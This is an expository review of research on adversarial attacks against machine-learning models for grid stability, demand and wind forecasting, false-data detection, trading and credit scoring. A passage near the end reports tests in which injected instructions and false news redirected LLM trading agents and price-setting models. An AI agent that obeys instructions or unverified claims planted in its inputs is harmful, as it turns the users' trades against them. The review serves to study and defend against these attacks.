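Researchers have tested machine-learning models that predict voltage stability, demand, wind output and electricity prices, or that detect false measurements, mostly on simulated grids or past data. Song, Tan and colleagues (2021) give one of the fullest accounts of what it takes to mislead such a model in *Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Smart Grid*. They trained a classifier to predict whether a grid's voltages would recover after a short circuit, then measured how much of its input had to change before it failed.

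### A stability classifier on a simulated grid

The grid was a standard research model of New England with 10 generators and 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. In each simulation, a short circuit struck a random bus, lasted 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and ended when one or two lines disconnected. Song and colleagues produced 6,536 voltage records and used 4,536 to train a neural network, 1,000 to validate it and 1,000 to test it. Each record holds 100 readings from every bus over the second after the fault, which makes 3,900 inputs. A learned model is attractive because a conventional simulation usually runs slower than real time, so its answer would come too late.

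The network classified 99.5% of the validation records correctly. All its errors were unstable cases that it classified as stable. These errors are more dangerous than false alarms, because a missed instability can delay the response and lead to a blackout, while a false alarm disconnects customers unnecessarily.

Song and colleagues then added random noise to the test records, capped at 0.2 p.u. in either direction. The noise was heavy, since with the distribution they used, about 84% of the readings would have moved by the full 0.2 p.u. Accuracy was still 99.3%. When they instead chose the direction of each change to mislead the network, with the same cap, accuracy fell to 45.4%. The two sets of changes were nearly the same size, so almost all the harm came from coordinating their directions, as expected under the linear account for a model with thousands of inputs.

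Accuracy alone doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the network made. The paper illustrates both kinds, an unstable record classified as stable and a stable one classified as unstable, but it doesn't count them separately. A grid operator would need those counts because the two errors have such different consequences.

With 15 of the 39 buses altered, accuracy never fell below 84.2%, but with 20 altered it fell to 45.5% in the worst case. Song and colleagues conclude that, as a rule of thumb, a perturbation has to cover about half the buses. But they tried only one set of buses for each number, and there are more than 600 million ways to choose 10 buses from 39. Another set might have given a different threshold.

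### Whether 0.2 per unit is a small change

A change of 0.2 p.u. is large by the study's own standard. Song and colleagues count a voltage as recovered when it is within 10% of its nominal value (0.9 to 1.1 p.u.). A change of 0.2 p.u. can make a healthy voltage of 1.0 look like 0.8, or a failing voltage of 0.75 look like 0.95. On a 345-kilovolt line, it is 69 kilovolts.

They chose the limit after searching for the smallest changes that would mislead the network and using the results as a guide, so it was bound to be large enough for some perturbations to succeed. For one type of perturbation, they compared limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 p.u. and described only the two larger ones as effective, provided that enough buses change. The 0.01 p.u. limit is much closer to the error one would expect from a working instrument. The 45.4% therefore shows how the network behaves under gross tampering,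 and is not evidence that errors too small to notice would make it fail.

After Song and colleagues retrained the network on perturbed records, it classified 98.2% of perturbed test records correctly under the same 0.2 p.u. limit. Despite the size of the change, the perturbed records still contained enough information to classify them correctly, and the original network had failed to use it.

A change to a photograph is small if a person can't see it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, point out that in a power system, automatic detectors also examine the data, and the readings have to obey physical laws. So there are at least three ways to judge a change in grid data: against the deviation that would count as an emergency, against normal measurement error, and by whether the altered readings still agree with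 one another. The 0.2 p.u. perturbations are not small by either of the first two standards, and Song and colleagues did not test the third.

### Why only some of the perturbations are believable

Song and colleagues compared six ways of constructing perturbations. Four tailor the perturbation to a particular record. This is easy in a laboratory, but on a working grid an attacker would need to obtain the full second of true readings and then replace them before the classifier uses them. The other two methods produce universal perturbations, which an attacker can prepare in advance. Song and colleagues therefore regard universal perturbations as the credible threat. They consider tailored ones much harder to carry out, but don't rule them out.

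The strongest tailored perturbations cut accuracy to 8.0%, while the universal ones cut it to about 50%. The universal perturbations had almost no effect until they altered many buses. Accuracy stayed above 98.6% with up to 15 buses altered, then fell to 62.8% at 20 buses for one type and to 50.0% at 25 for the other. Keeping the network's internals secret gave little protection, because universal perturbations made for a substitute network worked about as well.

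They consider universal perturbations as credible a threat as one that grid engineers have studied since 2009, sets of false measurements that agree with the grid's equations. Neither depends on the grid's readings at the time. But the comparison is incomplete, because measurements that agree with the equations pass the control centre's usual consistency check, and the voltage study did not require universal perturbations to pass it. Some of them might have set off an alarm before reaching the classifier.

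### Two defences for the stability classifier

Adversarial training worked well against universal perturbations. Song and colleagues added 1,000 perturbed records with correct labels to the training data, and universal perturbations then lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. The price was a clean accuracy of 98.6%, which means that errors on unaltered records rose from about 0.5% to 1.4%. The retrained network also still failed against one type of tailored perturbation when it covered 30 or more buses. (Ren and colleagues take a different approach and try to verify stability models mathematically.)

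Song and colleagues also tried a second network that cleans each record before the classifier reads it. It restored accuracy against most tailored perturbations made with full knowledge of the classifier. However, those perturbations were made without taking the cleaning network into account. They acknowledge this and say that constructing perturbations that account for both networks is an open problem. Their result is therefore no evidence that the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it. Even when the perturbations ignored the cleaning network, it let through up to 49.5% of one type of universal perturbation.

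In a longer journal version, *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, Song, Tan and colleagues propose a group of networks that vote. If the networks disagree too much, the system passes the record to a human expert. The best version either flagged or correctly classified every perturbed record, while flagging less than 8% of the clean ones. But the perturbations were again made to fool a single network, not the group. It is also unclear what the expert could do in time, since short-term voltage instability develops within seconds.

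### Forecasts of demand and wind

Attacks on demand forecasting are a better example of a small input change. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, studied three types of neural network that forecast demand from past demand, temperature, and weather and calendar indicators. They altered only the temperatures, by a few degrees, without needing to know the networks' internals. In simulations with real demand data, the resulting forecasts raised operating costs. Some also led to generator schedules that were impossible to follow, or to load shedding, in which the operator cuts off customers.

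A companion paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), reports results for Switzerland over 300 hours. Temperature changes of at most 1°F (about 0.6°C) shifted the load forecast by more than 500 MW at some times, and changes of up to 5°F produced errors of more than 1,200 MW. These errors are about 7% and 17% of average Swiss demand, which is roughly 7,000 MW. Weather forecasts are often wrong by 1°F, so a change of that size would hardly look suspicious.

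Part of the shift is legitimate, because people use more electricity for heating on colder days. But half a degree Celsius should not change a whole country's demand by 7%. If a model's forecast changes much more than real demand would for the same change in temperature, the model is faulty.

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) compared two wind power forecasting models in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*. One forecasts the output of individual wind farms from a series of predicted wind speeds, and the other forecasts output for the whole of Germany from weather maps. They distinguish perturbations that make the error as large as possible from those that push the forecast into a chosen range or towards a chosen pattern. The second kind may be harder to spot because the wrong forecast can look plausible rather than absurd.

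Each model received a score from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust), based on how much the attack damaged the forecast and how closely the forecast followed the attacker's chosen pattern. The wind-farm model scored above 0.78 in every test. The national model scored below 0.10, and adversarial training raised that to at least 0.46. The national model's weather maps contain many more numbers than the wind-farm model's short series of wind speeds, so the gap fits the idea that many small changes add up. It doesn't prove that idea, because the models also differ in design and task. The scores are hard to use in practice because they don't convert into megawatts of reserve power. Errors in the national model would matter more, though, because wind supplied about 20% of Germany's electricity consumption in 2021.

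### False measurements and the checks that look for them

A control centre can't observe the state of a grid directly. It receives readings of voltages and power flows, more of them than it strictly needs, and calculates the voltage and phase angle at each bus that fit them best. This calculation is called state estimation. In a simplified linear form, the readings *z* depend on the state *x* through

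$$z = Hx + e,$$

where *H* describes the grid's layout and *e* is measurement error. If the best estimate is *x̂*, the control centre raises an alarm when the residual

$$\|z - H\hat{x}\|$$

is larger than measurement error would explain.

A single faulty meter increases the residual because its reading is inconsistent with the others. False readings that are all consistent with a different but possible state leave the residual unchanged, because the estimator finds a state that fits them equally well. Liu, Ning and Reiter described this weakness, which is unrelated to machine learning, in 2009.

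Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, reproduced it with full nonlinear state estimation on a simulated 14-bus grid. False readings shifted the estimated phase angle at one bus by 4°, yet the test statistic stayed at 43.6 and no alarm went off. The same happened on a simulated 118-bus grid.

Learned detectors are supposed to catch false readings that the residual check misses, but adversarial examples can mislead them too. To succeed, a perturbation has to get past the detector without increasing the residual. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a method borrowed from image recognition failed to do both. As the perturbations grew, few fooled the learned detector, and the rising residual set off the ordinary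 alarm first. Researchers have since made perturbations that pass both checks, but these tend to weaken the effect of the original false readings. The need for physically consistent readings therefore gives grids some protection that image recognition lacks.

The amount of protection depends on the test. In one experiment, Hoque and colleagues allowed only altered readings that described a possible state of the 14-bus grid under the linear model. Their detector had to separate normal readings from false ones, and its macro-F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.33. For each class, this score combines the share of records the detector identifies with the share of its labels that are correct, and then averages the results for the two classes. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that labels every record normal scores 0.33 if there are equal numbers of normal and false records. In a variant with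 incomplete metering, the detector caught 26% of the false records, and training on similar examples raised that to 53%.

Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that readings consistent under the linear model are usually not quite consistent under the nonlinear equations that operators use. The nonlinear check detected such readings unless the attacker knew much of the grid's layout.

The detector in these tests was a random forest, a combination of 300 decision trees, so the results are relevant to tree-based tools such as ERCOT's. Because trees lack a useful gradient, researchers often compute perturbations for a neural network and then apply them to the trees. On a different data set, these transferred perturbations lowered the forest's score from 0.96 to 0.80, about the same as a random search did (0.79). Perturbations made for the forest itself lowered it to 0.67. Trees are therefore vulnerable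 too, and testing them only with transferred perturbations understates how vulnerable they are. The perturbations made for the forest changed the detector's inputs directly and ignored the physics, so they show the worst case rather than what could happen on a real grid.

A simpler check did better than the learned detector at finding consistent false readings. Normal operation uses only a small part of the space of possible states. On the 14-bus grid, 6 directions were enough to describe the normal pattern of 27 state variables. Hoque and colleagues measured how far each estimated state lay from that pattern, and compared this pattern test with a test for sudden changes. When false values drifted in at the slowest rate tested, the test for sudden changes caught 10% of the 50 cases and the pattern test caught all of them. Both tests had a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

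### Test scores that were too high

Hoque and colleagues also showed that detectors can look better than they are even without an attacker. They used 1,529 half-second windows of recorded grid and network data, covering normal operation and five kinds of attack. Neighbouring windows are almost identical, so when researchers shuffle them at random and set some aside for testing, as many do, the test set contains near-copies of the training data, which is a form of data leakage.

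With shuffled data, the random forest scored 0.96. Keeping blocks of time together lowered the score to 0.93. Training only on earlier data and testing on later data gave an average score of 0.88, and the score on the final quarter of the recordings was 0.80. The gap between 0.93 and the two lower scores comes mainly from conditions that changed over time.

Four other types of model also scored lower when tested on later data, with all five losing between 0.05 and 0.12. A network designed to use patterns over time scored highest on shuffled data, at 0.99, but dropped the most, to 0.87. Apart from a simple linear model, the models scored within 0.03 of each other on later data, so the choice of test affected their scores more than the choice of model did.

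Even 0.88 may be too high. Each kind of attack came from a separate recording session, so a model could learn to recognise the session instead of the attack.

Leakage between neighbouring windows is less of a problem in the 2021 voltage study because each record came from a separate simulation. But the training and test records came from the same simulated grid, with the same kinds of fault, so the 99.5% accuracy applies only to conditions the network was trained for and can't be used to estimate its accuracy after the grid changes.

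### When a wrong forecast does little harm

A large error in a model's output doesn't always lead to a large loss. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied demand response, in which factories save money by shifting electricity use to cheaper hours. They trained a neural network on German electricity prices from 2023 and 2024, perturbed its inputs, and calculated what a factory would pay if it planned production around the altered forecast.

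The researchers treated perturbations of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation as hard to notice. Within that limit, the factories kept about 90% or more of their savings. A 90 MW aluminium plant that would have saved €305,000 in November 2024 lost €16,800 of that saving. Only much larger perturbations eliminated the savings. At five times the limit, the same plant lost €401,500, more than the entire saving, so it would have been better off running at a constant rate.

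In the study, perturbations designed to swap the expensive and cheap hours in the forecast cost factories more than those designed to maximize forecast error. The swapping perturbations caused errors only a third to a half as large, while the error-maximizing ones mostly shifted the whole day's prices up or down. Suppose a factory has to buy its electricity in one of two hours, and the true prices are €50 and €100. A forecast of €150 and €200 is wrong by €100 in both hours, but the factory still picks the cheaper one. A forecast of €80 and €70 is wrong by only €30 in each hour, but the factory picks the wrong one and pays twice as much.

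This result usefully corrects earlier work by showing that forecast error alone is a poor measure of risk. However, Kortmann and Cramer looked at plots to judge what a person would notice, and did not test an automatic detector. They also assumed that a factory's choices leave the market price unchanged, which is reasonable for one factory but less so if many follow the same wrong forecast and move their demand to the same hour. The result also does not apply to stability assessment, where no mistake is as minor as buying power in a slightly more expensive hour.

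### From simulated grids to operating ones

A model can be very accurate and handle random noise well, yet still fail when many inputs change together. This finding is likely to carry over to real grids, because it has appeared in classifiers, forecasters and detectors, in neural networks and trees, and on both real and simulated data. The specific failure rates are less likely to carry over, because they depend on the perturbation limit, which readings change and what other checks the data pass through, all of which researchers chose.

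The best direct evidence on how grid size affects detection comes from the pattern test of Hoque and colleagues. On the 14-bus grid, it caught every slow change. On the 118-bus grid, it caught only 48% of changes at the slowest rate, although a theoretical calculation had predicted that it would catch nearly all of them. The test for sudden changes did worse on both grids. Even the 118-bus grid is small compared with a large operating grid, which has thousands of buses.

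Real grids are safer than the tests suggest in some ways. Other checks examine the data before it reaches the model, and operators can compare the model's answer with other information. The tests also often assume that the attacker knows the model fully. But real data contain faults and conditions that no simulation included, and a larger grid gives a model more inputs, both of which make real grids less safe. Zografopoulos and colleagues add that a grid runs continuously for years, which gives an attacker time to learn how a fixed defence behaves. None of these studies included a learned controller.

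The models that researchers attack also differ from those that have come closer to use. Zhang and colleagues mention a stability tool developed for the European transmission system and another validated on Entergy's grid in New Orleans. Both used decision trees, whereas the 2021 voltage study used a neural network that needs 100 readings a second from every bus.

The rule that about half the buses must change is the hardest result to extend to larger grids. The voltage study covered a single grid, so its results are consistent with needing to change either a fixed share of the buses or a fixed number of them. A fixed share would make a 3,900-bus grid much harder to mislead, because 1,950 buses would have to change, whereas 20 might still be enough if the number is fixed.

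## What tests on trading and credit models have found

Every order a trader places appears in the exchange's order book, so anyone who can trade can change the inputs to other traders' models. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of the book has to change before a price model fails. For two of the three shares studied, it was less than 1%. But the models were barely better than guessing even without these changes, so the result is hard to interpret.

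### Order-book models that barely beat chance

The data came from the Nasdaq exchange in September and October 2019 and covered Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. A snapshot every hundredth of a second listed the ten best prices on each side of the book and the number of shares at each price. The researchers reduced each snapshot to one number, the average price weighted by size:

$$\frac{p_1s_1 + p_2s_2 + \dots + p_{20}s_{20}}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{20}},$$

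where *p* is a price and *s* is the number of shares at that price. One minute of these averages gave a model 6,000 inputs. The model had to predict whether the average would rise, fall or change little over the next ten seconds. The three outcomes were about equally common, so a random guess would be right 33.3% of the time.

The tests used a linear classifier, a feed-forward network with four wide layers, and an LSTM (a network that reads a series step by step). A perturbation could only add whole shares at prices already in the order book. It couldn't change a price or remove anyone else's order. The table compares accuracy on unaltered data with accuracy after random orders and after orders chosen to mislead the model.

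| Share and model | Unaltered | Random orders | Chosen orders | Average size of successful chosen orders (share of book) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | 0.4% |
| Ford, feed-forward | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | 0.4% |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 37.3% | 21.8% | under 0.1% |
| General Electric, linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | 0.6% |
| General Electric, feed-forward | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
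| General Electric, LSTM | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | under 0.1% |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | 2.5% |
| Nvidia, feed-forward | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | 2.4% |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | under 0.1% |

The random orders were far larger than the chosen ones, yet they never pushed accuracy much below chance. The same pattern appeared in the voltage study. The feed-forward networks were slightly more accurate than the linear models on unaltered data, but they lost much more accuracy on altered data for Ford and General Electric.

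The Nvidia models were harder to mislead. An Nvidia share cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and its trading volume was about a fifth of Ford's. Goldblum and colleagues explain that when an order book holds so few shares, adding even one moves the weighted average noticeably. Their search calculated an ideal change and then rounded it to whole shares, which erased fine adjustments. They suggest that models of expensive, thinly traded shares may be more robust in general, but the search may also just have been badly suited to coarse steps.

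### How much accuracy there was to lose

The added orders cut the Ford network's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%, overturning about 80% of its correct predictions. Most of the lost accuracy was luck, because random guessing would be right a third of the time and the network did only about 3 percentage points better than that. An attacker who knew the right answers could overturn lucky guesses too, so the fall measures how sensitive the model is.

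An attacker can push accuracy far below 33% only if they know where the price is going. Without that knowledge, they can at most make the model's output unrelated to the price, for example by making it always predict a rise, and the model would still be right about a third of the time. But Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable trading models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points, so losing 3 points could wipe out a firm's profit.

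The models may not have had even this much skill. The researchers tested them on 10,000 one-minute samples and reported a standard error of at most 0.5 points. But the samples came from the first hour of trading on four days, which contains only 1,440 separate ten-second periods, so many samples overlapped. With 1,440 independent outcomes, the standard error would be about 1.3 points. The models' advantage over guessing ranged from 0.8 to 3.8 points, so the weakest may have had no advantage. The same uncertainty affects the results for random orders, which lowered the Ford network's accuracy by 3.4 points but appeared to raise the linear Nvidia model's by 3.3.

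### One fixed set of orders

Goldblum and colleagues call their first test unrealistic for three reasons. The attacker knows the correct prediction, and therefore the future price. The attacker also sees the whole minute at once, so orders at the start can depend on what happens at the end. The attacker also has full knowledge of the victim's model, although trading firms keep their models secret.

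A second test, on Ford data, removed all three assumptions. The researchers used past data to compute one fixed set of orders intended to make a model predict a particular direction. They then applied it to new data and to models they had not used to compute it. Among inputs that a model had correctly assigned to one of the other two classes, they measured how many switched to the chosen one.

Orders computed for the feed-forward network changed 36% of that network's predictions, 12% of the linear model's and 40% of the LSTM's. Orders computed for the linear model changed 10% of that model's predictions, 24% of the feed-forward network's and 31% of the LSTM's. In each case, the orders made up about 1% of the order book. The LSTM was the most robust model in the first test and the least robust here, which suggests that the first test understated its weakness, a problem called gradient masking.

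This is the more worrying of the two tests, because the attacker could in principle prepare such orders in advance. Its result is less certain, though, because the 36% comes from 123 of 341 inputs and the study gives no comparison with random orders of the same size. Both tests also replayed recorded data, so other traders could not react. In a live market, they would see the new orders and change their own, and some of the added orders would turn into real purchases and sales. Some of the patterns also resembled spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them and is illegal in the United States.

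### Small errors in a price feed

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, altered the prices a model receives without changing the market itself. They trained three types of neural network on minute-by-minute stock prices of large American companies. Each network read 25 minutes of data and predicted whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. The networks were right about 66% to 68% of the time on new data. That is high for this kind of task, so the test may have been easier than real trading.

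The perturbation was universal, computed from earlier prices and then applied unchanged to the following six weeks. It changed prices by about 0.02%, or 4 cents on a $141 share, and led the networks to predict a rise for more than 92% of inputs on average. They would have predicted a rise for roughly half the inputs without it, so 92% is not the attack's success rate. Because the test data contained equal numbers of rises and falls, predicting a rise nearly every time reduced the networks' accuracy to around chance.

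Random changes of the same size moved the share of predicted rises by no more than 2 percentage points on average. However, a second measure in the study, which seems to count every prediction that changed, was 40% to 44% for the universal perturbation and 16% to 18% for the random one. If so, random errors of a few cents changed about one prediction in six, but changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the first measure. This instability is a concern for engineers even if nobody is attacking the system.

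Such small changes matter partly because the networks' inputs included returns, meaning the change in average price from one five-minute period to the next. If the price rises by 0.05% between two periods, an error of 0.02% in one period's average price changes the return by 40%. The difference between the readings of the two voltage sensors described earlier was sensitive to small errors for the same reason.

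Perturbations made for one network worked almost as well on the others, which predicted a rise 93% to 95% of the time. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to the data-preparation code that the three networks shared. The result suggests a risk to traders who use the same open-source software, but provides little evidence about firms that build their systems separately.

The attacker in this study must control the data feed, either through a dishonest or hacked broker or by intercepting the data on its way to the trader. This is a much stronger assumption than being able to place orders. As a simple check for tampering, Nehemya and colleagues recommend comparing prices from several brokers, but they point out that extra feeds cost money and can disagree for reasons other than tampering. Retraining on perturbed data worked poorly. When 40% of the retraining data was perturbed, the share of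 predicted rises fell from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on unaltered data dropped from almost 70% to a little under 60%.

In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) tested a more modern forecaster, a network called N-HiTS, trained on ten years of daily prices for 360 large American companies. The network read 100 days of prices and forecast the next 20, with an average error of 3.5%. White-box changes to the price history, which are made with full knowledge of the network, doubled the slope of the forecast trend. A separate network, trained to tell real price histories from altered ones, was right only 57% of the time.

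The damage from a doubled slope depends on the original slope and, as with the electricity prices in Kortmann and Cramer's study, on how the firm uses the forecast. Doubling a forecast rise of 1% over 20 days to 2% changes the forecast by less than its usual error, but a firm that buys whichever share has the steepest forecast could still buy the wrong one.

### From wrong predictions to lost money

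Few studies trace an error through to a trading loss. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) cites a review of about 7,000 papers from 2013 to 2023, which found only six on trading systems under adversarial manipulation.

An attacker could target a trading model through social media without changing prices. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested three networks that predict the next day's price movement from past prices and tweets, using data on 88 shares from 2014 to 2016. Where a network had predicted correctly, the researchers added a copy of a real tweet with one word replaced. Their two methods of choosing the word reversed between 12% and 20% of these predictions. Random replacements reversed about 5% for two of the networks and 12% for the third.

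Xie and colleagues put the best accuracy for such daily predictions at about 60%. If an attack on a model with that accuracy reversed 16.5% of the correct predictions and none of the wrong ones, the model's accuracy would fall to 50%. But an attacker who doesn't know tomorrow's price can't target only the correct predictions. If the attack also reversed 16.5% of the wrong ones, accuracy would fall only to about 57%.

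They also simulated two years of trading with one of the networks. The portfolio ended at 43% of its starting value with the altered tweets and 75% without them. The altered tweets therefore cost the investor an extra 32% of the original stake, but the strategy lost money even without them. An article from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (2022) says that an investor who started with $10,000 would lose $3,200, which leaves out the $2,500 lost without any attack. The article also explains that the attack affects traders' predictions and profits and doesn't manipulate the share price.

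Rizvani and colleagues built a profitable trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's judgement of whether each headline was good or bad news for a company. They then altered headlines on a single day of a 14-month simulation, in ways a human reader can't see. Depending on the type of change, FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, misread 67% or 99% of the altered headlines. Annual returns fell by as much as 17.7 percentage points. The average loss was 3.67 points, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents. The system still made a profit overall, so its owner might never have noticed anything wrong.

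Unlike these simulations, *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) lets other traders respond. Miot simulated a market with 40 investors and one market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell, then added a trader who placed either random orders or orders designed to mislead. The market maker's average profit fell to 71% of its original level with the random trader and to 67% with the misleading one. Most of the harm therefore came from adding a trader who ignored the price, even when the orders were designed to mislead.

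The misleading trader lost about 50,000 on average, in a market where the market maker had been earning 177,000. The investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000. One difficulty for the trader was that a perturbation may require changes no trader can make, such as removing other people's orders. The market maker followed a fixed rule rather than one learned from data, so the experiment shows how misleading orders affect a market but not how a learned trading model would respond. It does suggest that a trader who misleads another will not necessarily profit from it.

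### What an applicant or a fraudster can change

A loan application is a row in a table that mixes amounts, percentages, categories and yes-or-no answers. This restricts perturbations more than in a photograph, where the pixels are all the same kind of number and each can change a little without affecting the others. An applicant can misstate an income but can't change a credit bureau's record of past defaults. The purpose of the loan can switch from a car to a wedding, but it can't change gradually. Some columns also determine others. For example, the monthly payment follows from the amount borrowed, the interest rate and the length of the loan, so changing the payment alone would reveal the tampering.

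*TabularBench* (2024), a set of robustness tests for models that use tabular data, specifies rules that altered inputs must follow. For loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, every value must stay within the range found in the training data, and ten relationships between columns must still hold. Seven of these relationships are nonlinear, so adjusting the other columns in fixed proportion is not enough to preserve them.

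Card fraudsters face a further restriction, because detectors often compare a payment with the customer's history or with other payments at the same terminal. A thief with a stolen card chooses the next payment but doesn't control either record. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) criticises earlier attacks on fraud detectors for assuming that the fraudster can see the card's previous transactions. Getting that access is much harder than stealing or copying a card, so success rates from such tests are weak evidence of how often ordinary card thieves would succeed.

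Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, show how much such restrictions matter. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on about 396,000 Lending Club loans. They mainly measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and all three models scored about 0.90 on unaltered data.

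In a preliminary test, any column could change by up to a tenth of its range, and the AUC fell to 0.74. With twice that limit it fell to 0.36, which means the model usually ranked a loan that defaulted above one that was repaid. The main test changed only what an applicant might plausibly misstate, such as income or existing debt. With the same method and the original limit of a tenth, the AUC stayed between 0.86 and 0.87 for all three models. The logistic regression predicted 7% fewer defaults than before. A lender would notice losses of that size, but the model would still work.

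Randomly setting some of the same columns to their highest or lowest values did about as much harm, with AUCs of 0.855 to 0.864. The random changes were larger, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the linear account predicts a small gap here, because its factor of √*n* is only 2 for the four numerical columns that could change.

The perturbations could be large in everyday terms. The limit was a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest values in the data. The median income was $64,000, and the highest was $8.7 million before the researchers removed implausible values. Even if the highest remaining income was only $250,000, the limit would allow a change of about $25,000, which a payslip would expose. Lenders who check documents or recalculate ratios themselves would block many of these changes.

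Niewzwaag and colleagues also retrained the models on perturbed loans, but the improvement looks too good. The AUC on perturbed test data rose to between 0.95 and 0.98, higher than the original models had scored on unaltered data, even though a perturbation should not make defaults easier to recognise. This is probably because the researchers designed the perturbations to make defaults look like repaid loans, so the alteration itself became a clue to the right answer. If so, the retrained models learned to detect this particular kind of tampering and might miss an applicant who misstated their income in another way. The study's other results also suggest this, since training on gradient-based perturbations gave little protection against random corruption.

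### Trading agents that read the news

Besides classifying headlines, language models can now place trades. In 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Such an agent reads prices, indicators and news, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena tested one built on GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, with 15 American stocks.

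Added instructions that tried to override the agent's trading rules changed 14% of its decisions, whereas added false market information changed 62%. When the researchers added nothing and ran the agent 150 more times, no decision changed, so random variation can't explain the difference. The rate for false information ranged from 34% to 87% depending on the stock. However, the main test covered just one trading day, and its thousands of runs were based on only 15 original decisions.

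A careful human trader who believed a false report might also sell, so false news does not quite fit the earlier definition of an adversarial example. The 62% therefore measures how readily the agent acts on unverified claims, and the study has no human traders for comparison. The 14% is closer to a conventional measure of whether irrelevant text can take over a model, and by that measure the agent did fairly well.

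The larger GPT-4o resisted some types of false information completely but still changed its decision 93% of the time for the most effective type, and the newer GPT-5 was no more robust. Having several agents debate the decision left the rate at 74%, while having several agents report to a single decision-maker cut it to 9%. This is promising, but an agent that ignored all news would score perfectly on this test and be useless for trading on news, and the study doesn't show whether the single decision-maker still responds to true reports.

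Other tests found very different attack success rates. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports a test on Bitcoin data in which 69% of fabricated items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a 93.4% success rate for attacks that used fluent altered text against financial language models such as FinBERT. The tests use different models and define success differently, so the figures don't show which kind of system is safer.

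The clearest case of a language model reacting to irrelevant input comes from price-setting rather than share trading. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated markets in which language models set prices for competing firms. They changed how they presented the market data to one firm's model by reformatting the numbers, reordering the entries or adding a sentence of commentary. Demand was fixed, and the model had been told what determined it, so the commentary was no reason to change the price.

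Lee and Park measured the effect on a profit index where 0 is the level under ordinary competition and 1 is the level under a monopoly. One pessimistic sentence lowered the index from −0.15 to −3.84 when the firms used Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the same sentence changed the index by 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.39 for 14 billion, 0.45 for 32 billion and 0.35 for 72 billion.

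Deleting the commentary before it reached the model removed the effect. This does no harm in a simulation where the commentary never contains useful information, but a real firm that did this would also lose the warnings that turn out to be true.

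## Learned controllers, and errors that build up over time

Unlike a classifier, a controller changes its own next input, which engineers call a closed loop. A wrong action leaves the system in a slightly worse state, and the next action starts from there, so a test that scores each output separately can miss most of the damage.

Many learned controllers are trained with reinforcement learning. The model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called a reward after each one. Training adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward over a whole run. The resulting rule for turning each observation into an action is called a policy.

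### How a small error grows in a closed loop

Let *e*(*t*) be the distance of a voltage from its target after *t* steps. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by a fixed factor *a* and adds a small push δ:

$$e(t+1) = a\,e(t) + \delta.$$

If *a* is 0.95 and the error starts at zero, it grows toward δ/0.05 = 20δ, where the 5% lost at each step equals the δ added. If *a* is 1.05, the existing error grows by 5% at each step, and the total exceeds 33δ after 20 steps and 2,600δ after 100.

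The controller can determine which of these two cases occurs. Suppose a voltage error grows by 5% a step when left alone, and a controller removes 10% of the error it measures. With accurate readings, the error is multiplied by 1.05 − 0.10 = 0.95 at each step. If every reading is 0.01 p.u. too high, the controller pushes the voltage down by an unnecessary 0.001 p.u. at each step, and the voltage settles 0.02 p.u. too low, which most equipment would tolerate. If the controller stops responding to the voltage but the same push continues, the factor returns to 1.05, and a voltage that started on target is more than 0.1 p.u. too low after 37 steps.

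A more accurate model helps much less in the unstable loop. Halving δ halves the final error in the stable loop, but in the unstable loop it only delays any given large error by about 14 steps. After the push ends, the stable loop loses half of its remaining error in about 14 steps, while the error in the unstable loop keeps growing. A model's average error is therefore a poor guide to a controller's safety unless one also knows whether the loop shrinks or amplifies past errors.

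The error in the stable loop is 20δ when the push always has the same direction, but typically only 3.2δ when the direction is random at each step. Coordinating small changes over time therefore increases their total effect, as coordinating them across thousands of inputs does.

### Perturbed observations as a mathematical problem

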